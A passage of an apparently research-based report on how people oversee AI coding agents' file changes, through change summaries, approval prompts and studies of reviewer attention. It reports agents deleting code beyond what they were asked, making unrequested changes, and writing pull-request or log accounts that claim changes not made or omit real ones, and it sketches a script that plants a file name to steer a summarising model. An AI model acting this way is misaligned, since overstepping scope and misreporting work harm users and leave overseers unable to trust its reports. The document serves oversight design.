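- Every recorded change belongs to exactly one line.
- The counts on the lines add up to the number of recorded changes.
- The reader can open each line to see the changes it stands for.

Let *C* be the set of recorded changes and let *L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L*<sub>k</sub> be the sets of changes behind each line. The first condition means that these sets cover *C* without overlapping, so |*L*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*L*<sub>k</sub>| = |*C*|. The second condition is redundant if the tool counts correctly, but it is the only one that Ana can check at a glance. Meeting it doesn't prove much by itself, because a summary that omits one change and counts another twice also adds up to 10,003.

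She can check a line's label by opening the line. A line labeled "10,001 photos resized" could include the deleted original and still meet the first two conditions, and she would find out only by opening it.

The test compares a summary with the record, so it can't reveal changes that the tool never captured. It also doesn't measure whether a summary is useful, because the full list passes and so does the single line "10,003 changes" if Ana can open that line.

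### A bare count

Ana would notice the three extra changes from that single line only if she knew exactly how many photos she had. They are 0.03% of the total, and if the script had also failed to copy three photos, the count would have been 10,000.

A separate count for each type of change works better here because Ana expected only new files. She would see 10,000 added, 1 modified, 1 with new permissions and 1 deleted. But how well separate counts work depends on the task. If the script had resized the photos in place and deleted one, it would have modified the other 9,999, and the edit to `.bashrc` would have brought the number of modified files to 10,000, exactly as many as Ana expected.

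### Grouping by folder and type of change

Grouping the changes by folder as well gives four lines:

```
/home/ana/                     1 modified
/home/ana/photos/              1 with new permissions
/home/ana/photos/originals/    1 deleted
/home/ana/photos/small/        10,000 added
```

The edit to `.bashrc` now has its own line even if the script resizes the photos in place. The main drawback is that the summary omits file names. "1 modified" in Ana's home folder could refer to a shopping list instead of `.bashrc`, so a tool should print the names whenever a group has only one or two files.

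Grouping hides an unwanted change when it has the same folder and type of change as the wanted ones. If the script had left a program called `update.sh` among the small photos, the last line would have read "10,001 added". Grouping by file extension as well would separate the program from the photos, but every extra criterion makes the summary longer. The summary also grows when a task touches many folders. If the photos were spread over 400 folders by date, Ana would get 400 lines for the copies alone, unless the tool merged them into one line for the parent folder and lost some detail.

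A summary can fairly safely reduce a new folder to its name, file count and total size, because the script had nothing there to overwrite. The same figures matter more for a deleted folder. The list for delete.sh, which opened with `/home (deleted)`, would have been harder to dismiss if that line had also given the file count and total size in gigabytes.

A change in a file's size can also reveal damage inside it. Wu and colleagues built an approval system called Caper, which runs an agent's command in a container and gives a language model a short report of the effects. In one case, a command for updating a database also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked the command.

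For small text files, Caper's report also includes the changed lines. When the researchers left these out, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. That is six more tasks out of 102, and harm rose from 4.2% to 20.8% when the tool was a compiled program but fell slightly when it was a chain of scripts, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, "modified" is plausibly too little information for a decision. Ana could hardly judge the edit to `.bashrc` without seeing the new line.

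Caper also shortens long reports, aiming for 4 KB and never exceeding 8 KB. Ana's full list would take up about 400 KB. When a report exceeds the target, Caper first groups by folder the files that a command read, then reduces them to counts, and summarizes the file changes last. It always states how many events of each kind it observed, included and omitted. The language model can't open the omitted events, so a shortened report fails the test, but unlike the output of `head`, it shows that something is missing. On one set of tasks, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace.

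For human readers, *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a map of a program's structure after each edit by an agent. It shows how many parts and connections the agent added, modified or removed, and the user can open the map level by level, from the whole system down to the code. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to add a confirmation email, then checks whether it also changed the login or payment code. Twelve developers used the tool on their own projects for a week, and the paper reports that it helped them see whether changes stayed within scope.

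The levels in *Rasoi* would suit a change list well, although the paper covers the structure of code rather than side effects on files. Its map would fail the first condition because it shows only the main modules, to keep it readable, and so could hide a small unrequested change.

### Listing changes outside the expected folder first

Ana asked for new files in `small`, so a tool could start with the changes it found anywhere else:

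```
Outside /home/ana/photos/small (3)
  /home/ana/.bashrc                      modified
  /home/ana/photos/originals/00417.jpg   deleted
  /home/ana/photos/people.csv            permissions 600 → 644
Inside /home/ana/photos/small (10,000)
  /home/ana/photos/small/00001.jpg       added
  ...
```

Reordering the list removes nothing from it, and the tool can still reduce the second part to one line. But the result depends on which folder the tool treats as the expected place for changes. If that were `/home/ana/photos`, perhaps because Ana ran the script from there, only `.bashrc` would come first. The deleted original and `people.csv` would be among 10,002 changes in the "expected" part, where Ana has less reason to look.

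Even a well-chosen expected folder doesn't help a tool put damage inside that folder first. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Treating the project as the expected folder would not have moved those deletions to the top. A tool could also list deletions and permission changes first in each part, since a task like Ana's rarely requires either.

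Going by the code from PaSh, Ana can get a similar result from version 0.2.0 of `try` by using the `-i` option to leave out paths that match a pattern. If she keeps the staged run and asks for its summary with `-i photos/small`, she gets a list of three files, although people.csv appears only as "modified". She then has to commit without `-i`, because the option also applies to commits and would exclude the 10,000 small photos.

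### A summary written by a language model

A language model could turn the same list into something like this invented example:

> The script created smaller copies of your 10,000 photos in the "small" folder. It also updated your shell settings and tidied up one original photo. It did not affect any system folders.

This is the easiest of the four versions to read, and Ana might well prefer it. But it describes a deletion as tidying up and leaves out people.csv.

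| Version | Each change in exactly one line? | Do the counts add up? | Can Ana open each line? | Where are the three unrequested changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | yes, in the only line | yes, 10,003 | if the tool links the line to the list | anywhere among the 10,003 |
| Grouped by folder and type | yes | yes, 1 + 1 + 1 + 10,000 | if the tool links each line to its changes | one line each |
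| Outside the folder first | yes | yes, 3 + 10,000 | yes, the individual changes are already there | the first three entries |
| Language model | no, people.csv is missing | no, 10,002 | no | two in vague terms, one nowhere |

Another model, or the same model on another attempt, might mention all three changes plainly. But a model that writes freely can't guarantee that its summary includes every change, while a program that sorts changes into groups can.

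A model can also add things that aren't there. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in automated code reviews, gives an example in which a programmer changed only how a program calls a service. The model's review comment warned of an SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database, although the changed code had nothing to do with databases.

The script can also influence the summary, because it names the files it creates and the model reads those names. A hostile script could create a file called `routine-changes-no-need-to-list.txt`. Wu and colleagues tell Caper's model to treat everything in the report as evidence, never as instructions, but they did not test it against an attacker who plants text this way.

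In a safer design, an ordinary program would group the changes and count them. The model would only order and describe the groups, linking each sentence to its group. The program could check that the model had used every group exactly once. The model could still write a misleading phrase such as "tidied up", but Ana could follow that sentence's link and see the word "deleted".

### The summary module for `try`

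According to Lamprou and colleagues, `try` has an optional module, try-summarize, that sends the output from `try` to a language model with two instructions. The first is to write a summary that a non-expert can understand, starting with the most important effects. The second is to say whether any of the effects touch sensitive directories. The researchers note that users could write these instructions themselves, but say both proved useful in practice.

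They tested only `try` itself, not the module's accuracy, and there seems to be no other published evaluation of the module. Zhong and colleagues showed agents lists of changes, but their projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code and the lists were short enough to read in full, so those experiments don't show how accurate the module is either. A useful test would plant known changes in lists of different lengths and count how often the summary mentioned each one.

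The module's description suggests two other weak points. It doesn't mention giving the model the user's request, without which the model would have to guess whether Ana wanted to keep her originals. The second instruction refers to directories, and a home folder isn't normally a sensitive one, so a model that follows it literally might not mention `.bashrc`. Checking changes against a fixed list of sensitive files, including the start-up files, would catch it every time without a language model.

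### The agent's own account

All of these summaries, including the language model's, are based on recorded changes. An agent usually also writes a closing message when it finishes a task, but it bases that message on the conversation, which contains the request, the commands it issued and their output. If the resizing script prints only "10,000 photos done", the agent may report that it resized 10,000 photos. That report would honestly reflect the conversation but omit all three unrequested changes.

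The message is still useful to compare with the record. If the agent reports a change that isn't in the record, it may not have made the change. If the record contains a change that the agent didn't mention, Ana should look at that change first.

Programmers make a similar comparison when they review a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code that comes with a written description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 of these from five agents, all from public projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from other users) on GitHub. They define inconsistency as the degree to which the title and description diverge from the actual changes, and they estimate it with a score:

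*s* = 0.3 *s*<sub>s</sub> + 0.4 *s*<sub>f</sub> + 0.3 *s*<sub>t</sub>

Here *s*<sub>s</sub> measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, *s*<sub>f</sub> measures whether the types of file it mentions changed, and *s*<sub>t</sub> measures whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as high inconsistency. If a description mentions new tests but no test file changed, *s*<sub>f</sub> can be 0. The score then can't exceed 0.6, so the pull request is flagged. A description that is far too short for the amount of code can still score 0.7 and pass. The score therefore seems better at catching false claims than omissions, but omissions matter more for finding unrequested changes.

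By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had high inconsistency. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 600 pull requests that the researchers labeled themselves, 74% of those the score flagged were clearly inconsistent, but the score flagged only 55% of the clearly inconsistent ones. The 1.7% is a rough estimate, and the true share could well be higher.

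To find out what was wrong with the descriptions, the researchers sorted 432 pull requests by hand into eight types. This group included partial mismatches, so it isn't the same as the 406. The three most common types were:

- phantom changes, where the description claims changes that aren't in the code (45.4%);
- understated scope, where it leaves out significant changes (22.0%);
- placeholder or incomplete text (18.8%).

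The researchers had used the score to choose many of the pull requests they sorted, so omissions may be more common than the 22% figure. Some phantom changes may also come from unfinished work. The researchers advise reviewers to check for empty pull requests and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggest that some agents wrote the description first and never made the changes.

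Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The association remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. However, the 55.8-hour average is based on only 115 pull requests, 77 of them from OpenAI's Codex. The researchers describe the extra 40 hours or so as wasted, but time to merge includes time when nobody is working on the pull request, and the inconsistent ones received slightly fewer reviews and comments.

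The study compares descriptions only with the code in a pull request, so it doesn't cover everything an agent did to a computer. A pull request contains only files that Git tracks in one project. If an agent resized the photos for a website and also edited Ana's `.bashrc`, the pull request wouldn't include the `.bashrc` edit, and a description that left it out would count as accurate.

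## Why reviewers miss changes they did not look for

A summary can cover every change on the list, and its reader can still miss an unwanted one. To catch that change, the reader has to look at it and then recognise it as unwanted.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to update the year at the bottom of her club's 399 web pages. It does, but it also edits `backup.conf`, and from then on the nightly backup skips the membership list. The change list has 400 entries, all ending in "modified". Ana opens 20 of them at random, so she has a 5% chance of opening the one for `backup.conf`. Even if she opens it, she may assume this file also had a year in it.

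Let *L* be the chance that she looks at the change, and *R* the chance that she recognises it as unwanted once she is looking at it. The chance that she detects it is

*D* = *L* × *R*

The table applies this to five ways of reviewing the list. The values for *R* are invented.

| What Ana reads | *L* | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 400 entries, at random | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| the same, but she knows the website's files well | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
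| a summary with one line for the pages and one for `backup.conf` | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| the same summary, plus the edited line of `backup.conf` | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| only the line "400 files modified" | 0% | – | 0% |

*D* can't exceed the smaller of the two factors. If Ana opens only 20 entries, her chance can't exceed 5%, however much she knows. A two-line summary removes that limit by raising *L*, but it hardly changes *R*, because she learns no more from the word "modified" in a list of two than in a list of 400. A summary can even lower *R* if its wording is vaguer than the entry it replaces, for example when a language model describes a deletion as "tidying up".

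The model is a simplification. Someone who worries about backups is more likely both to look for `backup.conf` and to understand the edit, so the two chances tend to rise together. Also, few people open entries at random.

### Position in the list

If Ana starts at the top and stops after 20 entries, *L* is 100% for those 20 and zero for the other 380. The average is still 5%, but which entries she reaches now depends on how the tool sorts the list.

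Programmers who review each other's code have the same problem, since most review tools sort the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of file order on 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a change to five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half saw those two files in swapped positions. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing `break`, a command that ends one case in a list of alternatives, which caused the program to overcharge British customers for shipping.

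| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule is statistically significant. The paper reports it as 64% lower odds, which sounds larger than a fall from 61% to 36% because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't.

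Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Since they did look at the last file, position may have affected whether they recognised defects as well as whether they located them. For each defect, about three quarters of participants said position had not influenced them.

The same team also counted comments in many pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to receive fewer comments and often come late in the alphabet.

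The evidence that a file's position leads reviewers to miss bugs in practice is much weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. The correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.022, which is close to zero. The measure is crude, though, because the later fix may be unrelated to what the earlier reviewer saw.

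The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. Reviewers may have read a file without commenting on it, but they probably read the thirtieth file less closely than they would have read it alone.

A list of file changes can be far longer than any of these pull requests, so an entry's position probably matters more there. A reader who might skim the last of five files may never reach the last of 400 entries.

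### Looking without noticing

People can also look straight at something obvious and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes the best-known demonstration, in which Simons and Chabris had people watch a video and count a basketball team's passes. Most counted accurately, but many failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

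Drew and colleagues repeated this with 24 experienced radiologists, who searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. If the four who reported the gorilla also looked directly at it, then 16 radiologists looked at it and only four noticed it.

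*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of experiments like the one in which radiologists overlooked a gorilla, also covers studies in which the unexpected object was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass. These studies are useful because overlooking a gorilla, which poses no danger to a patient, may not matter.

The review also mentions that noticing one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others, which matters for change lists too. Suppose Ana's 400 entries had included three unwanted changes instead of one. Her 20 random entries would then have had a 14% chance of including at least one of them. After finding one, she might well feel that she had found the problem and stop, instead of searching harder for the rest.

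It is unclear how much expertise helps. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the video, and none of the novices in the radiology experiment saw the one in the scan. Yet the subtitle of *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* is "expertise can increase inattentional blindness".

Ana has an advantage over the radiologists because `backup.conf` stays on her screen for as long as she likes, whereas the gorilla faded in and out as they scrolled through the images. But if she reads the list to check that the agent updated all 399 pages, her task is much like counting passes. She is looking for the entries she expects, and the one she doesn't expect looks almost identical to the others.

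### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

The radiologists didn't know that anything odd was coming, but the participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) knew they were supposed to check an agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. It shows the user its plan, a log of its actions with short summaries, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used or knew about agents.

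In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

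These results come from the person and the agent working together, so each wrong one is an error the agent made and the person didn't correct. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The one failure in the pizza task shows the risk of relying on an agent's own account of its work. The participant had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. They read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

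Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first. The researchers showed participants finished tasks and asked whether the results were correct.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong results caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | the agent's main steps as a diagram | 39% |
| Citation | a short text with links to screenshots | 52% |
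| Specification | the requirements of the task and the assumptions that the agent made | 65% |

Participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why they caught the fewest wrong results with the flowchart, which showed only the process. But participants used each display on different tasks, and the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23, so easier tasks might explain the whole difference.

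For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It kept the log and screenshots and added a checklist of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

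| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows, calculated from the paper's percentages and averages, make the result look worse than the headline figures do. The gain from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct answers, and both came from participants accepting a correct result. Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old one. They caught them 41 seconds faster, but they also felt more confident when they missed one.

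With so few people, even these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the extra confidence only just excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, participants saw a green check mark. An effect summary based on recorded changes would avoid that error, but it could still reassure people too much, for example by showing a green mark next to "399 pages updated".

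Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The agent in this study ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did while checking AI output, so their results show where people miss problems. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. One rarely looked through a coding agent's work unless something had gone wrong. Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

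In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which an automatic check reported with a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

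Participants readily found the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since the comment pointed to the problem and they had to pass the check before moving on. They had much more trouble with the silent defects, fixing 28 of 71 (39%). That rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

One silent defect was in a program that totaled what gym members owed. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example from the instructions didn't reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero and wasn't.

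The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
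| Recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

This allows a rough estimate of both factors in the model. If producing evidence of the defect counts as locating it, participants located it in 35 of 71 attempts, so *L* was 49%. They recognised it in 30 of those 35, so *R* was 86%. The product is 42%. (The two fixes without a targeted check don't fit this scheme, but counting them would make little difference.) In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect survived, participants never produced evidence of it.

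So *L* was the weak point, whereas most of the radiologists who looked at the gorilla failed to notice it. The difference is probably because these participants had to devise a test themselves. Someone who enters a charge and an equal refund expects zero and would be surprised by any other number. Ana has no such expectation when a summary shows her that `backup.conf` changed, so 86% is probably too optimistic for her.

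The generic checks are the most worrying because they can make a review look careful even though they are unlikely to reveal the defect. In 23 attempts, people did such checks and then handed in the code. In 34 of 43 cases, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who didn't averaged 5.8. Part of that difference is the time it takes to make the repair. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

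### A blank line in a deletion script

The studies so far concern answers and code rather than changes to files. Horowitz and Heer come closer with their study of ShellVis, the tool that shows a script's file changes beside each command. Seven programmers with between one and 20 years of shell experience used it for four tasks. In one, they had to delete the folders of users who had asked a web service to close their accounts. The researchers gave them a list of names and this script, which they said came from a code assistant:

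```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

The script deletes the folder named on each line of the list, but one line is blank. When the script reaches it, `$LINE` is empty, so the command becomes `rm -rf "users/"` and deletes every user's folder. This is the same kind of fault as in delete.sh, except that this code could have been fine with a different list.

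The paper reports that participants discovered the blank line, but not how many did, how long they took, or whether they noticed it in the file or in the display of effects. The study had no comparison group without ShellVis, and the task included the question "Is it correct?", a strong hint that it might not be.

Even a perfect score from seven people would prove little, because if only 65% of programmers could find the fault, all seven would find it about one time in 20. A sample this small is better suited to learning how people use a tool and where they run into trouble. For instance, several participants pointed out that ShellVis shows only one repetition of a loop at a time, so they can miss something odd in another repetition. With 400 names on the list, a reviewer who viewed 20 repetitions at random would have a 5% chance of seeing the one with the blank line.

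A list of net changes would solve that problem, since `try` would reduce all the damage to a line such as `users (deleted)`. Ana would still need some care to recognise the damage, because she asked for deletions in that folder and the line showing one is shorter than she might have feared.

All seven participants gave ShellVis the top rating for protecting their files, and several said it made them more confident. One expected to use language models more because with ShellVis "mistakes won't be costly," but that is true only of mistakes he notices before he runs the script for real. The researchers recruited participants through social media and acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already liked the idea.

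### How far these results apply to effect summaries

None of these studies measured how often people catch unrequested file changes with and without an effect summary, but an experiment to do so wouldn't be hard to design. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and compared how often the physicians noticed each. Researchers could similarly plant unwanted entries in change lists, then give half the participants the full list and the other half a summary.

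The experiment should record which entries people open, to distinguish failing to find an unwanted change from failing to recognise it. It should also include runs with no unwanted changes, because someone who rejects everything would catch every unwanted change. It would need far more than 12 people. If each person reviewed one list, it would take about 100 people per group to show reliably that a summary raises detection from 40% to 60%.

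Until someone runs such an experiment, the existing studies only suggest that a summary would greatly help reviewers locate items in a long list. In the third study of Magentic-UI, a clearer display saved participants time but did not help them catch more errors, so a summary may not help reviewers as much with recognising errors.

Detection is probably harder in real reviews than in those experiments. An error in the aquarium task was in the answer itself, so anyone who checked the answer thoroughly would find it. But an unrequested change can be present even when the requested result is perfect. Ana could confirm that all 399 pages show the right year without learning anything about `backup.conf`.

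Checking was also the participants' only task in the experiments, and half of the results in the third study were wrong. By contrast, Ana might review 50 lists in a row that contain nothing unwanted. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they stop looking closely after a run of successes, and people do the same with approval prompts.

In another respect, Ana's task is easier, because many unrequested changes are obvious once she sees them. It takes no skill to know that a deleted original photo is a problem, while many programmers would need a while to notice that a discount rule leaves out customers at level 2.

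### Remedies

The simplest way to help reviewers find unexpected changes is to put those changes first and mark them. Some evidence from code review suggests that order affects results. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes another team's test with 29 expert reviewers, in which a tool moved the files most in need of attention to the top. Reviewers wrote 23% more comments than they did with files in alphabetical order. They also identified the problem files more accurately, with precision up by 13% (fewer of their picks were wrong) and recall up by 8% (they missed fewer). These gains are modest and depend on how well the tool predicts which files need attention.

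Marks may also make people less careful about everything the tool leaves unmarked. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, cites research in which people were less likely to detect problems that an automated system had failed to address. If a tool marks three entries in red, Ana will probably look at those three and skip the rest. That is fine if the marks are reliable, but otherwise she may do worse than she would without them.

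Another approach is to ask users which changes they expect before showing them the list. Ana might say that the agent should modify 399 files ending in `.html` and nothing else. Comparing her answer with the changes the tool recorded reveals the only change she didn't expect, which is to `backup.conf`, and any pages the agent missed.

This could help with both steps because it shortens the list to one entry and presents that entry as something Ana has already ruled out. But the tool should make the comparison for her. People who were counting passes missed the gorilla, and Ana could likewise miss an unexpected change if she read the list with 399 expected ones in mind.

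None of these studies tested this on file changes. The closest evidence comes from the specification display, which listed requirements that someone could have written down before the task began. It had the best results of the three short displays. The interface based on it didn't help people catch more errors, but that interface mixed the requirements with a lot of other information, and participants didn't write the requirements themselves.

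Listing the expected changes in advance also has practical problems. Ana can predict what an update to her web pages will change, but not what a software installer will. A loose answer, such as "files in the website folder", would let the edit through if `backup.conf` is in that folder. People also change their minds, as some participants did in the first study of Magentic-UI when they added to their order after seeing the menu. That would have made any earlier list of expected changes out of date.

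For changes that a user can't predict, the assumptions in the specification display may be more useful. Participants liked them, and two used them to find errors. An equivalent for file changes might be "assumed that it could change the backup settings". The quality of such a list depends on who writes it, though, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand.

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists train to detect findings they weren't asked to look for, and may follow search strategies designed for them. Ana could similarly make a generic check more targeted by asking the same questions about every list: Did anything disappear? Can anyone read a file that was private before? Did a start-up file or a backup setting change?

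The Python experiment offers some support for this. Of the 40 attempts that included a check for a specific risk, 26 ended with a fix, while none of the 23 with only generic checks did. But the participants chose their own checks, and the better programmers probably chose better ones, so giving everyone the right questions might not produce the same results.

Telling people about their mistakes might also help. Participants in that experiment saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant. Some of the improvement may come from practice.

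A warning alone seems to wear off quickly. When a task with a silent defect came right after one with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance. If the drop is real, a reminder to be careful would have to appear with the list that contains the unwanted change. A tool that knew which list that was could mark the change instead.

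## Supervising agents with approval prompts and with effect summaries

Most agent harnesses don't show the user a list of changes. Their approval prompts show only the command, so the user has to work out its effects. Alternatively, the agent can work on staged files, and the user can review its changes afterwards.

### What an approval prompt shows

Zhong and colleagues print a prompt from OpenAI's Codex. The user had asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, one folder above the project. Codex asked for permission to run a single long command, and only one part of it changes anything:

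```
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo
```

Before this part come instructions that stop the script if a command fails or foo doesn't exist. After it comes another that prints every line with either word in it, so that the agent can check its work. A description of the effect would be much shorter than the whole command:

```
/home/user/foo   "hello" → "replaced"
```

To make an informed decision about approving the command, the user has to spot `sed -i` in it and know that it edits a file in place. The prompt also offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, but that rule would apply to every file, so the agent could later edit any other file with `sed -i` without asking. A rule that allowed only the exact full command would be safe but useless, because the agent will probably never issue that command again.

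Some products preview changes, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that they mostly do so for file edits, while the typical prompt for a shell command is a single line of raw text. A harness can't preview a shell command's changes the way it previews its own edits unless it first runs the command somewhere.

Three of the causes that Zhong and colleagues identified in their 290 reports concern approval.

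| Cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 80 | the user had let the agent run everything without asking |
| Uninformative prompt | 31 | the prompt showed a command but not its effects |
| Filter that reads only the command | 52 | the harness judged a command by its text and got the effect wrong |

One report can have several causes. The first two rows cover 105 reports between them, so six reports have both.

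Users often turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Disabling a single protection can also cause damage. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A filter is supposed to reduce the number of prompts by deciding which commands need approval. Codex has 120 built-in rules, and Copilot in VS Code has 122. But a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file, and attackers have found arguments that make some allowed commands write files or run other code.

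The counts include failures both when approval was automatic and when users read the prompts. They are not enough to tell whether automatic approval is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions run without prompts.

### How closely people read the prompts

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

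Developers who reviewed code closely were hardly more careful with approval prompts. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving actions without close review matters even when developers review the code, because code review would never reveal some side effects, such as a command making Ana's private key readable by everyone.

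Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new files) less often approved destructive commands, or three other sensitive types of action, without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, a preview of a command's effects might help in the same way, but cautious developers may just be more likely both to inspect diffs and to examine commands closely. The researchers leave the value of such previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

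Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and grow more relaxed.

Developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, so the 61% is not an error rate.

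Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar mixture. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). But 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay attention to permissions, so the results depend a good deal on the wording. A third said they had become less careful over time.

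Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless.

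Some interviewees described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also made unrequested changes to others. Another approval prompt for access to the workspace would hardly have helped, because the user had already granted it.

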